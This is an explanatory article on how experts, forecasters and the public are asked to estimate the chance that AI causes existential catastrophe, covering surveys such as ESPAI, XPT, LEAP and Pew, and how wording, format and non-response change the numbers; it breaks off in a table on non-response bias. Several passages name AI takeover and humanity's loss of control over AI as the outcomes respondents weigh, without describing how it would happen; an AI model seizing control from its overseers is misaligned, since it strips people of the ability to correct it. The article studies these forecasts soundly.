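# Expert and public judgements of how likely AI is to go well: how they are collected and how to read them

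## What people are asked to judge, and in what terms

Researchers have been asking people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) what they expect it to do to humanity for more than fifty years, and since about 2012 they have asked often and surveyed many people. AI scientists fill in questionnaires, forecasters with good records compete in tournaments, pollsters put plainer questions to the general public, and journalists ask famous scientists and company heads for a figure on the spot. Elicitation means getting a person to state a belief in a usable form, here usually a probability or a choice on a scale. Newspapers, campaigners and policy analysts quote the answers as evidence about how dangerous AI is. But the answers do not all concern the same thing, and treating them as if they did causes a good deal of confusion.

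### A probability for something that can happen only once

A researcher who gives a 10% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, has no past cases to count. An insurer can say that 10% of young drivers make a claim each year because it has records of many drivers, one in ten of whom claimed. There is only one human species, it has not yet gone extinct, and there are no records of similar planets from which to calculate a rate.

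The researcher's 10% is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 100% that expresses how strongly a person believes something will happen. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) distinguishes five concepts of probability, with uses that range from the clearly subjective, such as a guess about which football team will win, to the plainly objective, such as the chance that a radioactive atom decays in the next minute. Beliefs about AI catastrophe are at the subjective end of that range.

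One standard way to interpret such a number is in terms of betting. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* uses the example of a coin that has already landed under someone's hand. The coin is either heads or not, and "50%" describes the person's ignorance, expressed as a willingness to bet on heads at even odds. Similarly, someone with a 10% belief would consider it fair to stake $1 to gain $9. Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, so here the bet only defines what the number means.

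Philosophers usually also require consistency. On the subjectivist view, a rational agent's beliefs must at least satisfy the axioms of probability, according to Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability*. So the chances of all the possible outcomes must add up to 100%, and extinction within a century cannot be more likely than extinction at any time. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports an early poll, describes a web form that enforced the first rule by showing the running total in green at 100% and in red otherwise.

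Beliefs can be consistent and still be mistaken. A person who says 1% and a person who says 90% can both pass a consistency test. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that there is no historical record to draw on and no standard method of calculation, and the estimates it collects run from 0 to 99.9%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own estimate is 10–20%, said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

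A century without catastrophe would do little to show whether a 1% or a 10% estimate of the risk over that period was better. It has a probability of 99% if the risk is 1% and 90% if the risk is 10%, so it would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1. It would be strong evidence against an estimate of 90%, but most disagreements among experts are narrower than 1% versus 90%.

Many questions ask for a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another happens first. For example, the chance that a football match is called off if it snows may be high even in a town where it hardly ever snows. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point, and then asked how good or bad its long-run effect would be. They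 defined HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If someone gives HLMI a 60% chance of arriving this century, and catastrophe a 20% chance if it does, their overall probability of catastrophe is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%, leaving aside any catastrophe from less capable machines. That person could accurately report either 20% or 12%, so readers need to know whether a figure assumes that HLMI arrives.

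Conditions can also form a chain. In a pilot study, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of forecasting very accurately in earlier tournaments) to suppose that AI matched top human researchers at AI research tasks by 2027. It asked how likely progress would then be to run at more than three times its recent rate, and whether extreme effects on society would follow if it did. The probability of the whole sequence is the chance that AI matches top researchers by 2027 multiplied by the conditional probability of each later step.

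The usual shorthand in conversation and in the press is p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term was circulating on a web forum by 2009 and reached the newspapers in 2023, but it has never had a fixed definition. According to Axios, some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Many give no time limit. These differences can change the figure a great deal. Grey and Segerie list Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, at 46%, which is his probability that humanity will have irreversibly spoiled its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability of an AI takeover at only about 20%.

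### Where the numbers come from

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites together the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20% for a catastrophic turn, an estimate of 10–25% from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and a survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. These are different kinds of evidence, although the quotations may all be accurate and the proposal notes that the survey question was conditional.

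A number from a named individual records that person's view on a certain date. In June 2024 Hinton gave one figure above 50%, based on his own view alone, and another of 10–20%, which allowed for what other people think. Nobody had asked Bengio and Amodei the same question in the same words. Journalists also do not pick people at random, so the average of a list of such figures describes little beyond the list.

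A survey of a defined population puts the same questions to many people from a group whose membership is specified in advance. Grace and colleagues, for example, surveyed researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. Such a survey can describe the whole group, provided that those who reply resemble those who do not. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Pew Research Center study, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel that Pew recruits by random sampling of home addresses, and weighted their answers to match the American population. The researchers had no reliable description of the whole AI profession against which to weight the answers of their 1,013 experts, so they present those results as the views of only the experts who responded.

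The organisers of a forecasting exercise select judges for their knowledge or track record and try to get careful estimates from them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that supplies background data with each question and ties part of the reward to accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, whereas Pew aims for ten to fifteen minutes with its public panel. Forecasting exercises and surveys can overlap. Like survey researchers, Murphy and colleagues also reweight the experts' answers to match a wider list of people whom policymakers would be inclined to consult.

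Researchers who collect hundreds of answers must then summarise them. Suppose five people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median, the middle answer when they are ranked, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by the number of people, is 20%, which nobody gave and four of the five would consider too high. The mean is higher than the median because most answers are close to zero and none can be below it, so any outliers are high and pull the mean up.

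The mean and median of the same answers can differ widely. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have an even chance of existing, using the term in a looser sense, for machines that do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from the time of the poll to 5000, so very late answers could raise the mean well above the median. For extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment within a hundred years, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. Grey and Segerie cite only the mean and call it extinction risk, although the question also covered futures in which humanity survives without control over its fate.

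Another way to summarise the answers is to report the share of people whose estimate reaches some threshold. In the invented group of five, 40% give catastrophe a chance of at least 10%. Headline writers like this form because the numbers are large, but a hasty reader can easily mistake "38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance" for a 38% chance.

### Catastrophe, balance and feeling

Some survey questions are about the probability of disaster, others about whether AI will do more good than harm, and others about how people feel about AI. Even a well-run survey may therefore not cover catastrophe. One person's answers to these different questions can seem contradictory but still be consistent.

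An imaginary engineer, Anna, answers the five-option question that Müller and Bostrom used about AI's long-run effect on humanity. She gives 35% to "extremely good", 30% to good on balance, 15% to more or less neutral, 10% to bad on balance, and 10% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". One newspaper could accurately call her an optimist, since she gives good outcomes 65% and bad ones 20%, while another could accurately report that she sees a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. If a pollster then asks whether AI in daily life makes her more excited or more concerned, she may say concerned, perhaps because she is worried about that 10% or because she is thinking of her job.

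In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these net optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

The phrase "on balance" is also hard to interpret, because Anna's 65 against 20 compares how likely good and bad outcomes are but leaves out how good or bad they would be. If she thinks extinction would be far worse than a splendid future would be good, her five numbers may describe a gamble she would rather not take. She could then support slowing AI down without contradicting those numbers.

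McClain and colleagues asked whether AI would have a positive or negative impact on the United States over the next twenty years, and whether people felt more excited or more concerned about its growing use in daily life. Neither answer gives a probability of catastrophe, and the first question covers one country over twenty years, which is much narrower than humanity in the long run. Answers about concern are even harder to interpret. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserved, they could not tell from the replies whether respondents thought a scenario especially likely, especially disastrous, or both.

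### How the practice grew, and who uses the answers

In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered a question on the eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial. Müller and Bostrom sent their own poll, in 2012 and 2013, to about 550 people: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and in two on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. They received 170 responses and published a short version in 2014 and the full chapter in 2016. They stressed that they wanted to "gauge the perception" rather than obtain well-founded predictions. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts began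 its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it repeated in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 round, which reached 2,778 researchers.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The tournament rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, and one aim was to learn whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. Pew put matching questions to the public and to experts in 2024 and published the comparison in April 2025. Two months later the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same experts, superforecasters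 and members of the public repeatedly, so it can track how each person's view changes in a way a single survey cannot. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 LEAP for the first time repeated a question from its opening round, on AI's impact on society by 2040.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that works on risks from advanced AI, recommended $1,071,000 over two years for the institute's expert panel. Murphy and colleagues write for policymakers, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) combines expert surveys with prediction markets and computing trends to help decision-makers plan under uncertainty. The treaty proposal instead cites its figures to argue for halting the race towards superintelligence, and Müller and Bostrom argued that theirs justified research into the risks. Journalists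 want a number they can explain quickly, as they did during the public alarm over p(doom) in September 2026.

These uses do not all need the same answer. Knowing that informed people do not put a danger near zero may be enough to decide whether it deserves any attention. A government choosing between two policies needs to know how much the danger depends on its choice, and a bare p(doom) does not include that information. LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, partly filled this gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that, for many of the questions about major harms, forecasters considered specific scenarios of AI progress so that the institute could estimate part of the extra risk that comes with rapid progress.

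## How the wording of a question changes the answer

The writer of a question about AI catastrophe must decide which outcomes count, by what date they must happen, whether respondents should assume that very capable AI exists, and in what form they should give their number. ESPAI offers the best evidence of how these decisions affect the answers, because its organisers ask about roughly the same danger in four ways and choose at random who sees three of the wordings. If two large random groups answer differently, the wording is the likely reason, since the groups contain similar mixes of people.

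### Four wordings in one survey

In the 2023 round, every respondent answered the question about HLMI's long-run effect on humanity by dividing 100% among five kinds of impact. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports the following answers from 2,704 people.

| Kind of impact | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as humanity flourishing more and more | 23% | 10% |
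| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

Each respondent's five numbers had to add up to 100%, so the means do too, but the medians add up to only 75%. The median answer on each row usually comes from a different person, so the column of medians doesn't represent any one respondent's view.

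Near the end of the survey, each respondent also received one of three more direct questions. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a deadline. The last column of the next table shows the share of respondents who answered at least 10%, as reported by Grace and colleagues.

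| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" as the cause, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" as the cause, "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" in the five-part question | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

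In the loss-of-control row, the median, the mean and the share of worried respondents are all higher than for the general question. Yet losing control of AI systems is only one way that AI advances could cause human extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent gave contradictory answers. Perhaps naming a mechanism helps people picture the disaster, while "future AI advances" leaves them to think of causes on their own.

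The median doubled from 5% to 10% with only a small shift in the answers. Many respondents choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when the share answering 10% or above passes half. Here, that share rose from 47% to 51%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods argues that the four wordings support one another. A person who gives 5% for the next hundred years must give at least 5% for all time, and a person who gives 5% for one cause must give at least 5% for all causes together. So the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more. This inference is sound, but it reveals little about how far above 5% the answers are. The mean varies by about a factor of two across the wordings, from 9% to 19.4%.

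### Extinction, disempowerment and mass death

The direct questions ask for one probability that covers both extinction and disempowerment. The organisers combined them on purpose, because they care about any future that is effectively the end of humanity. As AI Impacts acknowledges, this means nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. There are hints that the fraction is low: some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster when they had the chance, and in conversation AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. A newspaper that reports "a 5% chance of human extinction" has therefore probably overstated what the median respondent believes about extinction. The choice of word may also affect what respondents imagine, since "extinction" suggests something like an engineered plague and "disempowerment" suggests a gradual handover of decisions to machines.

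The organisers of the XPT asked separately about extinction and about a catastrophe in which at least 10% of the world's population dies within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 20% chance of catastrophe, counting all causes and not only AI. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. The experts' figure is six times the superforecasters' for extinction but only about twice for catastrophe, so the choice of outcome changes how much the two groups appear to disagree as well as how alarmed they appear.

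Neither of these outcomes includes a world in which everyone stays alive but machines are permanently in control. The ESPAI questions do include it, so part of the difference between ESPAI's 5% and the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction caused by AI by 2100 may come from what each question counts.

### By when

In principle, the deadline in a question can change the answer a great deal, even if the respondent's belief about the yearly risk is the same. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.1% every year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *t* years would then be 1 − 0.999^*t*, or about 1% over ten years, 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

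In ESPAI, adding a hundred-year limit to the question made little difference to the answers. The median was 5% with or without the limit, and the mean was 14.4% with it, compared with 16.2% without. Taken at face value, these means imply that respondents place almost nine-tenths of the danger within the next century (14.4 ÷ 16.2 = 0.89). That view is coherent if they expect HLMI within decades and think the danger is concentrated around its arrival. But respondents may instead have answered the more general question "how dangerous is AI?" and paid little attention to the date. Asking the same people about several dates would help to distinguish these explanations, but ESPAI gave each respondent only one version.

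Answers changed much more in a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together 22 people, some sceptical of AI risk and some concerned about it. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the result in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. The institute then asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, adding cases where AI at least halves the human population and greatly lowers wellbeing. To that question, the sceptics answered 30% and the concerned group 40%.

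Karger takes this to mean that the two groups disagree strongly about when the danger will come but much less about whether it will. That may be right, but the institute changed the outcome as well as the deadline, so some of the sceptics' jump from 0.1% to 30% may come from the milder disasters on the list rather than from the extra nine centuries. The groups' answers are far apart for 2100 and close together in the longer forecast, so how much they seem to disagree depends on which forecast is quoted.

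### Taking HLMI for granted

The five-part question tells respondents to assume that HLMI gets built. The three direct questions do not. A person's overall probability of catastrophe is an average of two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely HLMI is:

P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI) × P(catastrophe if HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(catastrophe if no HLMI)

In ESPAI, the mean probability that AI would ruin humanity was 9% when the question assumed HLMI and 16.2% when it did not. The answer assuming HLMI should be the higher one, because machines that outdo people at everything presumably have more ways to ruin humanity than weaker machines.

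Suppose someone agrees with both averages and gives HLMI an 80% chance. Worlds with HLMI contribute 0.8 × 9%, or 7.2 percentage points, to their total chance of catastrophe. The other 9 points have to come from the 20% chance that HLMI isn't developed, so they would have to put the chance of catastrophe without HLMI at 45%. That is five times the 9% chance with HLMI, and hardly anyone can believe that weaker AI is so much more dangerous than stronger AI.

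Both medians are 5%, so the discrepancy comes mostly from people who gave high answers. The format is a likely cause. A researcher who writes 40% in an empty box has to consider only one outcome. In the five-part question, the same 40% leaves only 60% for four other outcomes, which may all seem quite possible, so the researcher may lower the 40%. Some of the differing answers may also not conflict, because some respondents may not regard permanent loss of control as "extremely bad", for instance if they imagine benevolent machines, and may have put it under a milder heading. The four wordings in ESPAI differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the assumption.

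The XPT comes closer to isolating the effect of the assumption. Its superforecasters gave a median forecast of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. When the organisers asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence, or AI with a similarly transformative effect, arrives by 2070, that median more than quadrupled. According to the formula, the assumption should raise the forecasts of people who doubt that such AI will arrive by then, but not those of people already certain that it will. Conditional figures therefore remove disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive, but not about what it would do.

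### Boxes, blanks and a middle option

ESPAI respondents typed in their probabilities of extinction, but for some other topics they ticked a range. One group of 299 people judged an argument about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that does nearly all research speeds up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. Of the five ranges offered, 23% chose the lowest, "quite unlikely (0–20%)". Another group of 298 typed in the chance that HLMI would dramatically speed up progress, and gave medians of 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. These are different claims, so the results can't be used to compare the two formats. But ranges are less precise, since someone who ticks "0–20%" may mean one in a million or nearly one in five.

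If a question about catastrophe offered only broad ranges of probability, ESPAI's median of 5%, the 3% from the XPT's AI experts and the superforecasters' 0.38% would all fall in the lowest range, and a long-running dispute would look like agreement.

Asking people to write a percentage in a blank introduces other errors. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared blanks with a line running from 0% to 100% on which people mark their answer. The line produced fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people who are less comfortable with numbers, and its answers seemed slightly more closely related to health, which the survey was measuring. An answer of 50% is especially misleading if the person means "I have no idea", because ten such answers in a hundred contribute five percentage points to the mean. Grace and colleagues had to discard answers from about 200 AI researchers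 who gave an AI milestone a lower probability of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

Some survey writers try to prevent such errors by explaining the scale first. Before asking for forecasts, the questionnaire for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, explains that 50% means an event is as likely as not and 0% means it will certainly never occur. How people enter their answers matters for whole distributions as well as for single numbers. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) controlled the information that ordinary people saw, which let them check people's answers against a correct one. People could be highly accurate, but their accuracy depended strongly on how they were asked.

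The five-part question also has a middle option, "more or less neutral". Respondents gave it 21% on average, compared with 52% for good outcomes and 27% for bad ones. Without a middle option, they would have had to move that 21% elsewhere. If they had split it in proportion to their other answers, good would have risen to 66% and bad to 34% with no change in their opinions. If they had moved all of it to the bad side, the result would have been 52% good and 48% bad, and the same researchers would have looked evenly divided. ESPAI has no version without the neutral option, so nobody knows which result is closer to how they would have answered.

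Other surveys ask people whether they agree with a statement instead of asking for a probability. In a 2022 survey of researchers who study language technology, summarised by Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that it is "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A researcher who puts the chance at 5% could honestly agree or disagree, because "plausible" has no agreed threshold. The 36% therefore depends on both how likely respondents think the catastrophe is and how they interpret the word.

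### Every task or every occupation

The most striking wording effect in ESPAI is on the dates respondents forecast. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when HLMI would be feasible and others when "full automation of labor" would be. The two definitions are nearly the same, but HLMI requires machines to outdo human workers at every task, while full automation of labor requires them to do so at every occupation. Both groups were told to ignore whether anyone would use the machines.

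An occupation seems to be either a bundle of tasks or one large, complex task. A surgeon, for example, reads scans, cuts, stitches and talks to families. Once machines are better and cheaper at every task, they should be better and cheaper at every job, including surgery, so full automation of labour should come no later than HLMI. But the 2023 respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2047 and full automation of labour an even chance by 2116, 69 years later. In 2022 the dates were 2060 and 2164. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016.

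The organisers do not know why the HLMI and labour questions produced different answers, but in the preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues list several possible reasons. The HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the labour question did not. The labour question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name one of the last occupations that machines would take over, so respondents had just been thinking about hard cases. Some people may have included physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks. Others may have taken "automation" to mean the actual replacement of workers, despite being instructed otherwise. If either of the last two explanations is right, those respondents were answering two different questions, so their answers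 were not inconsistent.

A smaller change to the HLMI question also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of HLMI after 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both versions, but the first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away. The numbers in the question may act as hints, since asking about a 90% chance suggests that HLMI is coming and asking about 40 years suggests that it may take a while. Grace and colleagues weight the two versions equally because they do not know which is more accurate.

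If a change in wording can shift AI researchers' answers about their own subject by decades, their answers about the fate of humanity, which also depends on politics and war, deserve less trust as exact numbers. Grace and colleagues similarly warn that even the average of thousands of replies may be a poor guide when seemingly trivial changes in wording produce large changes in the answers.

The medians for the outcome questions were close (5%, 5%, 5% and 10%), which shows that small edits to the wording make little difference. A thoroughly different description of catastrophe could still produce a surprising answer, because the outcome questions resemble each other more closely than the two automation questions do. The three direct questions share most of their words, and the five-part question gives "human extinction" as its example of an extremely bad outcome. For automation, nobody had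 noticed from the HLMI question alone that asking about "occupations" would add seventy years.

Comparisons over time are safer because the organisers keep the wording nearly constant. Forecasts of full automation moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 under both descriptions, so researchers did come to expect it sooner. The size of the shift still depended on the wording, at 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations.

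### Percentages and odds

A much larger effect appeared in a survey of the public that the XPT's organisers ran alongside their tournament. They asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and the median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, participants saw ten events with their odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

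The estimate for AI extinction had fallen from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. A person who changed their answer this much would go from thinking AI extinction is far more likely than death by lightning to thinking it is a hundred times less likely.

The organisers changed both the format and the list of examples, so either could have caused the effect. Some of the examples quoted here are extremely rare events, and people may have picked numbers close to those, which psychologists call anchoring. Separating the two explanations would require one group that sees the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another that answers in odds after seeing only everyday risks. AI Impacts knows of no other observation of the effect.

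One argument that odds come closer to what people believe is that a percentage box invites whole numbers from 1 to 99. Someone who thinks that extinction has a chance of 1 in 100,000 would have to write 0.001%, which few people ever do. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a guide to presenting numbers to the public, notes that frequencies may work better than percentages for chances below 1% for this reason. Careless answers can also push the average up, because when the true belief is close to zero, a mistake can raise the answer a lot but lower it only a little. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes this effect along with a general tendency to overestimate rare events. In an American poll by Rethink Priorities, the most common answer about extinction from AI by 2100 was around 1%, although the median was about 15%.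 For many people, 1% may be the smallest number that comes to mind.

But odds have problems too. Pighin (2023) reviews evidence that people find the 1-in-X format hard to calculate with and that it distorts their sense of how likely something is. Readers can even take 1 in 700 for a bigger chance than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number. A participant who makes this mistake may add zeros to express more worry. People can also add zeros without much thought, whereas a percentage box at least makes them choose between 1% and 10%.

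AI Impacts makes a good case that AI researchers' percentages mean roughly what they appear to mean. A researcher whose real guess is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, and is unlikely to enter 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and those answers would be hard to explain if 5% were a clumsy way to write a minute chance. The organisers add that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and have presumably met other small probabilities in doing so, give somewhat higher answers, with a median of 9% against 5% for the rest, according to Grace and colleagues. This last argument is weaker, because they may have thought about the subject so much because they were worried.

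Given these points, the typical researcher's 5% is very unlikely to mean one in a million, but it could mean 2%. Nobody has tried the odds format on ESPAI's respondents. In the experiment on the public, the same people's median answer moved from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, so most of them probably had no number in mind that either format could have recorded. They may have had a vague view, such as "possible but very unlikely", and picked a number that looked small on the scale they were given.

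In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He says that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low, and finds them more useful for comparing groups. One reader's reply to the institute's plans, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggests first measuring how well each forecaster handles small probabilities, then giving more weight to the more reliable ones. It also favours comparative questions, such as whether AI extinction is more or less likely than a large asteroid impact, which people could answer without producing a tiny number.

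### One set of beliefs, many headlines

Wording can change the published number even when the respondent makes no mistakes and the question doesn't sway her. Suppose that Anna, the imaginary engineer, gave her 10% for "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" on the condition that HLMI is built, and that it consists of 4% for extinction and 6% for permanent disempowerment. She gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever being built and sees no risk of existential catastrophe from weaker AI. She thinks three-quarters of the risk comes from loss of control and the rest from deliberate misuse. She expects half of each kind of risk to fall within the next hundred years.

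| What the pollster asks Anna | Her calculation | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment, assuming HLMI | 4% + 6% | 10% |
| The same, without assuming HLMI | 0.8 × 10% | 8% |
| The same, from loss of control only | 0.75 × 8% | 6% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from any AI cause within 100 years | 0.5 × 8% | 4% |
| Extinction only, at any time | 0.8 × 4% | 3.2% |
| Extinction only, within 100 years | 0.5 × 3.2% | 1.6%, or about 1 in 63 |

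Anna's highest answer is more than six times her lowest, and a journalist could call any of them p(doom). If a pollster offers ranges, she ticks "0–20%" every time. Asked whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would turn out well, she gives 65%. If there is no neutral option, and she spreads the 15 percentage points she would have given it proportionally over the other options, she gives 76%.

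Reporting the share of respondents whose answers reach some threshold can exaggerate such differences further. If every respondent believed exactly what Anna believes, the share giving at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe would be 100% when the question assumes HLMI and 0% when it doesn't.

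## Who is asked, who replies and how replies are combined

A person's judgement can affect a published figure only if the survey organiser has their name and they open the email and fill in the form. The organiser then decides how much weight to give each answer and how to combine them. Each of these steps can change the result, even when the wording of the questions stays the same.

### The list, the invitation and the reply

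For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues tried to write to everyone who had published the year before at any of five large AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Names on the papers | about 21,800 |
| Email address found | 20,066 |
| Working email address | 18,459 |
| Replied | 2,778 |
| Answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 |

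Of the 18,459 researchers invited, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. The drop from 2,778 to 1,321 should not bias the results, because the organisers chose at random who would see that question. The drop from 18,459 to 2,778 is more worrying, because the researchers themselves decided whether to reply.

A fixed list stops enthusiasts from passing the form to like-minded friends and lets outsiders check who belongs on it. But the choice of venues determines who counts as an AI researcher. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list of venues omits the main conferences on AI ethics. People who publish there often study present harms such as discrimination, and they may well consider extinction less likely. When the organisers expanded from two venues in 2022 to six in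 2023, they found that respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample. This suggests that the choice among technical venues makes little difference, but it doesn't show whether including ethics conferences would.

Interviewers who want arguments rather than percentages recruit differently from survey researchers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. The interviewers found seven through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and earlier interviewees. They asked earlier interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with their own views. This brings in a good range of views, but percentages from these 25 people can't be generalized to a larger group.

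Grace and colleagues tested whether offering money would raise the response rate to their survey, which took about 16 minutes. They offered one pilot group $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, and offered another group nothing. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. Larger offers may not raise the rate further. Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, told a critic that an offer of $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

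The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, because the organisers wanted people to decide whether to take part before they knew that extinction would come up. They did the same in 2016, when more people gave up partway. Grace (2017) reported in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that only three quarters of those who agreed to take the survey reached the question about good and bad outcomes. In the end 355 people answered it, and nearly four times as many did not.

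In the 2023 survey, 95% of those who answered any question reached the final page. AI Impacts calculates a worst case for how much dropping out and skipping questions could have biased the extinction result. It assumes that the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people in the sample, and that the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

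### Whether worried researchers reply more often

None of this helps with the 85% who never replied. If researchers who fear AI are more willing to take part than those who find the fear silly, the results overstate how worried the field is, a problem called non-response bias. A commenter called lilly argued under Grace's post that a 15% response rate is too low to rule out this bias. Leading medical journals expect a response rate of at least 60% before they publish a survey. A computer science professor had also told lilly that colleagues seemed less worried than the results suggested.

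Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher, replied by asking how large the bias would have to be. His question has a simple answer in terms of odds, which are a probability divided by the probability of the opposite (a 20% chance is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25). If worried people are *k* times as likely to reply as others, the odds that a respondent is worried are *k* times too high, so dividing by *k* corrects them:

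true odds = observed odds ÷ *k*

On the five-part question, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 57.8% gave them at least a 5% chance. The next table applies the correction to each share separately. Respondents count as "worried" if their answer reaches the threshold at the top of the column.

| How much likelier worried people are to reply | True share giving 10% or more | True share giving 5% or more |
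|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 38% | 58% |
| 1.5 times | 29% | 48% |
| 2 times | 23% | 41% |
| 3 times | 17% | 31% |

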